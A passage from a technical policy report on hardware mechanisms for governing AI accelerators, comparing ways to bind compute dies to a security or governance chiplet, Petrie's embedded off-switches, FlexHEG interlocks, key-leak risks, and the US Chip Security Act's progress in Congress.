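4. The compute die checks the signature against its fuses and only then turns on its arithmetic units.

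The compute die won't receive the right signature if its security chiplet has been removed, replaced or imitated, or if the die itself has been moved to another package. The die stores no secret for this purpose, so opening it doesn't help an attacker imitate the chiplet. To detect replaced firmware, the die must also check a DICE certificate for the chiplet's firmware and compare the firmware hash with a signed list of approved versions.

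Pairing alone does not ensure that the chiplet is next to the compute die, because the signature proves only that the compute die can reach it. An owner could move the compute dies abroad and send their nonces over the internet to the chiplets in the approved data centre. A time limit on replies prevents this. After the signed exchange, the dies can agree on a shared session key and switch to message authentication codes, which the hash circuit described earlier can compute in about 0.4 microseconds. If the compute die rejects any reply that takes longer than 1 microsecond, the chiplet must be within 150 metres, even if it answers instantly and the signal travels at the speed of light.

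The compute die should repeat this quick check while it runs. If it checks only once, an attacker who defeats that check, for instance with a voltage glitch, can then disconnect the chiplet.

### A package identity and the memory stacks

The integrator can also combine the identities of all eleven parts into one value:

P = H(ID_S ‖ ID_C1 ‖ ID_C2 ‖ ID_M1 ‖ … ‖ ID_M8)

Here S is the security chiplet, C1 and C2 are the compute dies, and M1 to M8 are the memory stacks. The integrator signs the hash P, and the security chiplet recalculates it at each start-up and includes it in the attestation report. If any part's identity changes, P changes and an outside verifier can refuse the report, but the hash doesn't stop the compute dies from running.

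The method only works if each part can prove its identity. In the example package, the security chiplet and the compute dies can do this by answering a nonce with a private key. Eight of the eleven identities in the hash, however, are memory stacks' serial numbers, which are easy to copy. An attacker can fit an altered stack that returns the old number, and P stays the same. If each layer of a stack counts as a die, the hash gives cryptographic evidence for only 3 of the package's 107 dies.

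An altered memory stack doesn't help an owner avoid a licence check inside a compute die, but it could copy model weights. It could also undermine workload verification by returning false data when the verifier takes a snapshot. If the accelerator kept its usage count in memory, the stack could restore an old count, so usage counts should stay in the security chiplet.

Each memory stack could be authenticated if its supplier agreed to add a private key to the logic die at the bottom. Otherwise, the compute dies could encrypt and authenticate everything they store in the stacks, with protection against replay, so that an altered stack could destroy data but not read or falsify it. Without either measure, the integrator should certify only the three dies that can be authenticated.

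### Withholding firmware or link keys

Designers can make the security chiplet necessary by storing something in it that the compute dies need, such as the firmware they load to start up. But as with firmware locked behind a PUF cover, one leaked copy would defeat the protection in every package. Each compute die should therefore accept firmware only with a message authentication code from its own paired chiplet, so that the protection depends on the pairing rather than on keeping the firmware secret.

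Link keys are better for binding the compute dies to the security chiplet because they are random and change often. If the chiplet supplied a new key for the main link every 15 minutes, the two compute dies would lose contact with each other soon after losing the chiplet, provided they could not agree on a key themselves or open the link unencrypted. Each die could still work alone with its own memory, so this method also needs a check inside each die.

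Blackwell GPUs already release their session keys for confidential computing only after the attestation chain validates, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This protects a customer's data but doesn't bind the compute dies to a security chiplet, because the owner can turn confidential computing off and use the GPU normally.

### Embedded off-switches

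James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the licence check inside the compute silicon, in thousands of small security blocks. Each one works independently:

1. When the die powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the owner passes to the authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser signs the nonce, and the signature is the licence.
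3. The block checks the licence with a public key wired into its circuit and increases its allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops a small but necessary function, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block takes up to 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use up to about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's whole surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

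In Petrie's main design, the blocks contain no secret that a laboratory could extract. But a nonce is then just a random number, so the authoriser can't tell which die it came from. An owner could request licences for registered accelerators and submit nonces from smuggled ones. The licences would still cap total computing, but they wouldn't determine where it happens.

One of Petrie's variants would solve this by forming each nonce from the block's own identifier and a counter, so that a licence works only in that block. The counter needs about 2,000 bits of one-time-programmable memory for five years of daily licences. Writing those bits requires a high voltage from outside the block, and an owner who cut that supply might be able to reuse a licence.

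Off-switches bind the compute dies to the authoriser, not to the security chiplet. Any rule that the chiplet enforces separately, such as a usage limit, therefore needs another way to bind the dies to the chiplet. The authoriser could provide this by refusing to renew a licence until it receives a valid report from the chiplet listing the identifiers of the blocks in its own package.

### An interlock in the data path

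*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead places FlexHEG's guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor can inspect the instructions and data going in and out, sign claims about them and, if configured to, block work that breaks a rule.

In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component that all data must pass through to reach the accelerator. The accelerator's designer then doesn't have to reveal how it works. The interlock also controls which other devices receive the keys to decrypt its traffic, so it can limit how many accelerators work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes such limits as a way to enforce policy.

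*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists four possible sites for the interlock: the accelerator die, a nearby chiplet, the memory, or a separate network component. The closer the interlock is to the compute circuits, the more traffic it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with other accelerators, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe.

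If the security chiplet in the example package served as an interlock for external traffic at the H100's rates, it would need about 33 of the 32-gigabyte-per-second encryption engines assumed earlier. Protecting the link between the compute dies would require 314 engines on each die. The external interlock would need far fewer engines, but it couldn't monitor what the compute dies exchange with each other or with their memory. If a model fits in one package, the interlock could monitor only the data entering and leaving that package.

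Without further protection, the owner could replace the interlock with plain wires. FlexHEG relies on its secure enclosure to prevent this. An active interposer could make the replacement harder, because it also carries the wires between the dies. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs that put a physically isolated root of trust in the active interposer.

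### How the methods compare

The ratings below are inferences from how each design works, not results of attacks on real hardware. They assume the owner has not altered the compute dies and the package has no enclosure. "Blocks" means the compute dies can't do useful work, "reveals" means an outside verifier can notice the change, and "misses" means neither.

| Owner's action | Paired keys | Package identity | Withheld firmware or link keys | Licence checks in compute dies | Interlock |
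|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the chiplet | Blocks | Reveals | Blocks | Blocks unlicensed use | Blocks until rewired |
| Exchange it | Blocks | Reveals | Misses, unless keys are specific to the package | Blocks unlicensed use | Misses |
| Imitate it | Blocks | Reveals | Blocks until the firmware or keys leak | Blocks unlicensed use | Misses |
| Replace its firmware | Misses, unless the dies check the hash | Misses | Blocks if the chiplet's secrets are sealed to approved firmware | Blocks unlicensed use | Misses |
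| Move a compute die | Blocks | Reveals, if the old package still reports | Misses, unless keys are specific to the package | Blocks unlicensed use | Misses |
| Ignore the chiplet | Blocks only at start-up, unless checks repeat | Misses | Blocks when the link key changes | Blocks unlicensed use | Blocks if no other path exists |

Paired keys with a firmware check and repeated, timed exchanges are the best basis for binding the dies in the example package. This combination covers all six cases with little extra hardware. Its main weakness is that a well-equipped owner could try to find and disable the few circuits in each compute die that act on the result. Spreading those circuits across the die, as Petrie does with the security blocks, would make them harder to disable.

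Binding doesn't protect against dies that were already malicious when they were made. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives enough protection during design and manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes a system that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. Gateways hash the cluster's network traffic, and passive optical splitters let each side observe components it doesn't trust. This avoids the binding problem, but the gateways can't monitor activity inside a package.

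### Who controls the firmware

Replaced firmware is the most serious of the six cases for governance because it needs no physical attack. The silicon is genuine, the enclosure is intact and the identity is valid, but the firmware no longer enforces the rules. Anyone who can sign firmware, including someone who has stolen the signing key, an employee, or a company acting on its government's orders, can replace it on every package at once.

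Attestation reveals the change only if the verifier knows which firmware versions are acceptable. For the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, the verifier compares the firmware measurements with reference values from one NVIDIA service and checks with another whether certificates have been revoked. If NVIDIA approved a version without the rules, the verifier would accept it. A government that doesn't want to depend on NVIDIA would have to inspect the firmware and keep its own list of acceptable versions.

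Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could jointly approve FlexHEG's rules, and that the guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it installs an update regularly, for example every three months. This would stop an owner from keeping a flawed version forever, although the flaw could remain usable for up to three months after the fix. To enforce the deadline, the guarantee processor would need a clock that the owner can't stop, which isn't necessary for an allowance counted in operations, as in Petrie's security blocks.

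If updates are compulsory and every state in an agreement must approve each one, any state could stop all the accelerators by refusing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows different approvals for different kinds of update, so security fixes could need fewer signatures than changes to the rules. But someone would have to check that a supposed security fix doesn't also change the rules.

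### Yield, repair and outages

Pairing the dies after the final test wastes few good parts. If burning the fuses fails in one compute die in 10,000, the integrator loses about 20 of every 100,000 packages that have two compute dies. Attaching the security chiplet ruins more packages, about 100 of every 100,000 if each attachment succeeds 99.9% of the time.

Security blocks also add area that can contain defects. If 70% of compute dies would otherwise work, making each die 0.5% larger lowers the yield to about 69.9%. Repairing imperfect dies, which makers often do, poses a harder problem. Google's Ironwood, for example, includes logic repair. If a security block is faulty, the maker must be able to switch off the compute unit it controls too, because a repair setting that switched off only the block would let an attacker bypass the block.

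Permanent pairing makes an accelerator unusable if its security chiplet fails. If 0.1% of security chiplets fail each year, a fleet of 100,000 packages loses 100 otherwise working accelerators annually. The integrator could allow a new pairing after a repair, but replacing a die in a finished package is rarely practical, so this option would help attackers more than repairers. The example package should therefore not allow it.

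Licences can also cause outages. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, so operators have time to restore a broken connection, and sending them by satellite or on storage devices in an emergency. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off. If a power cut restarted 100,000 example packages with 10,000 blocks in each compute die, they would need 2 billion licences. At 100,000 signatures per second, the authoriser would take more than five and a half hours to issue them. Covering more work with each signature, or using fewer blocks, would shorten the wait.

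The nonces also have to leave the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of output and notes that sending it may raise concerns about secretly exporting data, especially from data centres with no internet connection. Ten kilobytes is enough for about 600 blocks with 16-byte nonces. With 10,000 blocks, each compute die would send 160 kilobytes.

### If a signing key leaks

The damage depends on which key leaks.

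| Leaked private key | What the thief can do | Packages affected |
|---|---|---|
| One security chiplet's key | Imitate that chiplet | One |
| Integrator's key for package identities | Certify altered packages | Any whose verifier trusts the key |
| Firmware-signing key | Install firmware without the rules | All that accept the key |
| Licence-signing key | Issue unlimited licences | All with the matching public key |

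A leaked licence key is the hardest failure to recover from in Petrie's design. The public key is part of the circuit, which prevents an owner from changing it but also prevents the regulator from replacing it, so the affected dies would remain unlocked permanently. Using different keys for different batches limits the damage, but a foundry would need at least one new mask for each key. Keeping the keys in fuses would be cheaper and would allow replacement, but it would give attackers another setting to change.

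Losing the licence key is also dangerous, because no die could get a new licence. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign together. If signing requires any three of five parties, a thief has to compromise three of them, and the accelerators keep working unless three lose their keys or refuse to cooperate.

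## Whether a standard governance chiplet could carry AI oversight

Accelerator makers could all use the same governance chiplet, a small die with a public design and a standard interface. It would hold the package's root of trust, answer location checks, count usage and check operating licences. If each maker designed its own security chiplet instead, a government or auditor would have to examine every design separately.

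Nobody appears to have proposed a standard governance chiplet for AI oversight, but most of the parts exist. Petrie and Aarne list a nearby chiplet among the possible sites for FlexHEG's interlock, though they don't suggest that competing makers share one. UCIe has a Security Director that checks the other dies. Rambus and several academic groups have designed security chiplets and interposers for integrators that distrust their suppliers. Governments would instead use a governance chiplet to check the integrator and the owner. The chiplet has no specification, prototype or published cost, so the figures below are rough estimates.

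### The case for one shared die

The main advantage of a standard governance chiplet is that inspectors could examine the whole die. At the rate Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28-nanometre chip, one microscope could image a 10-square-millimetre chiplet in about 15 days, compared with 3.4 years for a large compute die. The software would raise roughly 3,700 false alarms, which a small team could check. To have a 95% chance of finding an alteration present in 1% of the chiplets, inspectors would have to destroy and image a random sample of 299. Imaging the sample would take a dozen microscopes about a year.

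A chiplet that handles only keys, licences and control messages doesn't have to be fast, so it could come from an older factory that a government trusts, as an active interposer could. Many more countries have such factories than can make a modern compute die.

Sharing the chiplet would spread its cost. If design and audits cost $50 million, the cost per package would be $50 over a million packages but $2,500 over the 20,000 a small company might sell. Outside verifiers would also need only one report format and one list of approved firmware.

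A shared design can also be built into each company's own dies, as with Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that many companies can use. Everyone can then audit the same public design, and there is no separate chiplet for an owner to remove. With a separate die, though, inspectors can examine the finished silicon without seeing a maker's trade secrets, and a different factory can make it.

### The case against

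The chiplet can't enforce anything unless the compute dies stop working without it. Each maker would have to add the pairing circuits described in the previous section to its own compute dies, which outsiders can't easily inspect. Inspectors could disconnect the chiplet in a few sample packages and check that the compute dies stop. This test would expose a maker that left the circuits out, but not one that hid a bypass triggered by a secret 128-bit code. A maker working with its own government might have a reason to include such a bypass.

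Makers also use their own links and start-up procedures, and they don't have to adopt UCIe. A chiplet that only authorises work needs just a slow management connection, so proprietary links between compute dies are less of an obstacle than they may seem. But each maker would have to design its start-up and firmware loading around a part it doesn't control, and a shortage of that part, or a late fix to it, could delay the whole product.

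Area and latency depend on what the chiplet does. If it only checks identities and licences, it adds a few square millimetres to the package and almost no delay to computation. If it also acts as an interlock, it needs about 33 encryption engines, as estimated in the previous section. If each engine at 28 nanometres took up four times the area of the 12-nanometre core described earlier and ran at half the assumed speed, the chiplet would need 66 engines. These would occupy about 15 square millimetres, not counting the authentication circuits. An interlock of this size is feasible, but only for external traffic.

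An old manufacturing process also makes the chiplet easier to attack, because larger transistors and wires are easier to target with a laser or an ion beam. The chiplet would also hold the keys that attackers want most. If cheap and expensive accelerators contained the same chiplet, attackers could practise on the cheap ones.

A flaw in the shared design would affect every maker's products. If five makers each designed their own security circuit, and each design independently had a 10% chance of a serious flaw, all five would be flawed in only one case in 100,000. A shared design of the same quality would have a 10% chance of being flawed in every product, so separate designs are better for preventing a failure across the whole installed stock. But the chance that at least one of the five designs is flawed is 41%, and an owner who wants to avoid the rules could look for accelerators that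 use it. A shared design is therefore better for stopping buyers who can choose their accelerators. Thorough audits would improve the odds for the shared design.

### The alternatives

| Option | Security against the owner | Added cost | Time to first use | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance chiplet | Good if the compute dies need it and it resists laboratory attacks | One small die, and about 0.1% of packages lost in attaching it | 5 to 7 years | All major accelerator makers, a standards body, a foundry and assemblers |
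| Function in each compute die | Hardest to remove, but hard for outsiders to inspect | Up to about 0.5% of die area for Petrie's security blocks, less for a single circuit | 2 to 4 years | Each accelerator maker separately |
| Board-level device | Weak, because the owner can reach its wires and replace it | One extra chip per board | 1 to 2 years | Board and server makers, plus the accelerator maker if the accelerator is to depend on it |
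| Software attestation | Only as good as the existing keys and firmware | Very little per accelerator | Months to a year | The accelerator maker, and the owner who runs the software |

The times are estimates, not published schedules. The governance chiplet takes longest because companies must agree on a standard before designing products around it. The UCIe Consortium outlined its security design in 2023 and in November 2026 released UCIe 4.0, which includes reports of each die's state. If a governance standard also took about three years, and accelerator makers needed another two to four years to build it in, the first products would arrive in the early 2030s.

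Older accelerators would still be in use by then, but their share of total computing power would depend on how fast that total grows. If it doubled every year and every new accelerator had the chiplet, half of the total would be covered after one year and seven-eighths after three. If the total stayed the same and accelerators lasted five years, coverage would rise by only a fifth of the total each year. Software attestation can work on many accelerators already installed.

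A board-level device could also be added to some existing servers. But attacks on server memory have shown that someone can cheaply tap or interrupt wires on a board, so the device would mainly suit owners who accept inspections. A function in the compute die is the best choice for enforcing a licence against a hostile owner, provided the authority trusts the die's maker.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

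The US bill closest to putting such checks into law doesn't require a governance chiplet or any other new hardware. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. It would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, which could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. In July 2025, a marked-up version from the U.S. House of Representatives changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which more easily includes measures outside the chip.

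The latest detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding to the annual defence bill.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What exporters must be able to verify | Location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the main rule | 180 days | One year |
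| Reports of tampering | Mandatory | The Commerce Department may require them |
| Stronger mechanisms to study | Tamper prevention, workload verification, changing how illicitly acquired chips function | Tamper prevention, plus anything else the department considers appropriate |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional for the department |

The June amendment lists three acceptable mechanisms and lets the department approve others. The first is a regular on-site audit or inventory, so a company could comply by having someone count its accelerators. The second is a regular attestation by a reliable company that all the products are accounted for. Here "attestation" means a company's statement, not a signed report from a chip. The third is a location check in which the product uses secure software or firmware to exchange messages with a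 trusted server.

The amendment adds that it does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches and geofencing (which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area). The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concludes that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. That overstates the protection in the June text, because the department could still choose to require stronger mechanisms later, even though the text does not direct it to.

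If the June text became law in December 2026, the main rule would be due in December 2027 and the first study of stronger mechanisms in December 2028. The department would then have up to two years to require any of them, so a hardware requirement could take until December 2030. The study would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale, which researchers working on enclosures and binding badly need to know. The department could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and that its other powers were not enough to deal with foreign competition.

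Even strict rules under this text would cover only part of AI oversight. They would apply to exported data-centre products, to detect smuggling, and would not cover accelerators inside the United States. Limits on AI training or an agreement between countries would need separate rules.

### Its progress in Congress

The defence bill is a good vehicle because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the version the full House had passed by October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Lawmakers then had to agree on a final package.

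On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only Scott's approval. The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment.

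The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of 4 December. Congressional leaders expected to release the package within days, and its wording may differ from the June amendment. Faisal says the measure would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is consistent with that amendment. Such a requirement would again not need new hardware.

### Industry, NVIDIA and Bill Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the Act. Its president, John Neuffer, objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to a governance chiplet, which nobody has built, but a weak one to the June amendment, which accepts a manual inventory. Location checks have also had some testing. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions demonstrations on NVIDIA H100s that used communication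 delays.

Some critics mainly want engineers to evaluate the technology before Congress mandates it. A letter from CCIA, the Cybersecurity Coalition and other trade associations urged lawmakers to work with the semiconductor industry and NIST, the US standards institute. This advice is sound for any mechanism that can stop an accelerator, because a new way to control a chip remotely also gives attackers a new target. The June amendment partly follows the advice by requiring an assessment and public consultation before the rules.

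The industry is divided. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies signed a letter backing the Act. They argued that better verification would give chip companies more confidence and lead to faster export approvals and larger sales. Under both versions of the bill, the department would assess whether it could relax export controls for products with these mechanisms.

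NVIDIA publicly opposed backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips, but seems to have been more flexible about tracking in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips and cosponsors the Act. Foster said NVIDIA representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, but never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

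On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for US government audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. NVIDIA will also continue checking products at customers' sites.

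EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software estimates where the GPUs are using data from servers and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That distance adds about 0.3 milliseconds to a round trip through optical fibre. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to distinguish Singapore from mainland China but not to identify a building. Voltgrid News also notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

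Fleet Intelligence shows that location checks can begin without a governance chiplet. But the customer runs the software, and a smuggler would not install it. As with FlexHEG's "all OK" signal, somebody would have to investigate each accelerator that stopped reporting.

Foster wants to go further than tracking. Reuters reported that his original plan included preventing chips from starting up without a proper licence. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before each chip could connect. Such a requirement would create much more demand for secure hardware than the Chip Security Act. But current GPUs already have a root of trust, so makers would probably start with a firmware check and move it into a later compute die.

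### Foreign buyers and China

Foreign buyers may distrust an accelerator that a US agency can track, and may distrust one it can switch off even more. DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even a tracking mandate would suggest growing US government control and raise doubts about the security and privacy of American technology. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which discusses an earlier draft of the act, warns that poorly designed rules could erode the trust that US dominance in semiconductors depends on.

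A public design would resolve some of these doubts. Buyers could test sample chiplets and check the design for hidden functions. But a buyer who found no flaws could still lose access if the US government controlled the licence key. Buyers who object to US control would need a say in who signs licences and firmware.

China opposes the current bills altogether. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who said the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Liu was objecting to export controls, so the statement doesn't show how China would respond to a shared chiplet that applied equally to both countries. But it would be hard to convince China that a mechanism developed to enforce US export controls was neutral.

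Two rival countries could develop the chiplet together and each choose random samples to destroy and image. They could also put two governance chiplets in each package, one made by each country, and let the compute dies run only when both authorize it. Neither country would then have to trust the other's chiplet to enforce the rules. But either country could stop every accelerator, and each would worry that the other was using its chiplet to spy through the shared power supply. Using two chiplets would also double the number of accelerators lost to chiplet failures.

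### When it would add assurance

A governance chiplet would be worth adding to the existing roots of trust under these conditions:

- **Every maker's compute dies need it.** Inspectors must be able to test this on packages they choose themselves, and some trusted party must check the relevant circuits in each compute die.
- **Owners can't easily buy accelerators without it.** If one large maker stayed out, buyers who wanted to avoid the rules would go there. An agreement that covered NVIDIA but not Huawei would have this problem.
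- **Opening one package doesn't unlock the others.** Extracting one chiplet's keys should cost more than the use of one accelerator is worth.
- **No single company or government controls the firmware and licence keys.** Several parties should have to sign, as Petrie recommends for licences.
- **The makers can recover from a flaw.** They need firmware updates and a second, independently designed chiplet ready for new packages, because they can't replace the die in accelerators they have already sold.

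Detecting smuggled accelerators doesn't justify meeting all these conditions. Software checks, inventories and site visits are available sooner, and they suit a law whose only test is whether products have reached a prohibited country. For enforcing licences in one country, building the function into each compute die is simpler than adding a separate chiplet, and it could use a shared open-source design.

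The case for a governance chiplet is strongest in an agreement between countries that don't trust each other's chipmakers, since both could inspect the same small die. They would still need a way to check the compute dies for a hidden bypass without revealing the makers' designs. Until someone shows how, research on the connection between the chiplet and the compute dies would be more useful than a standard for the chiplet.
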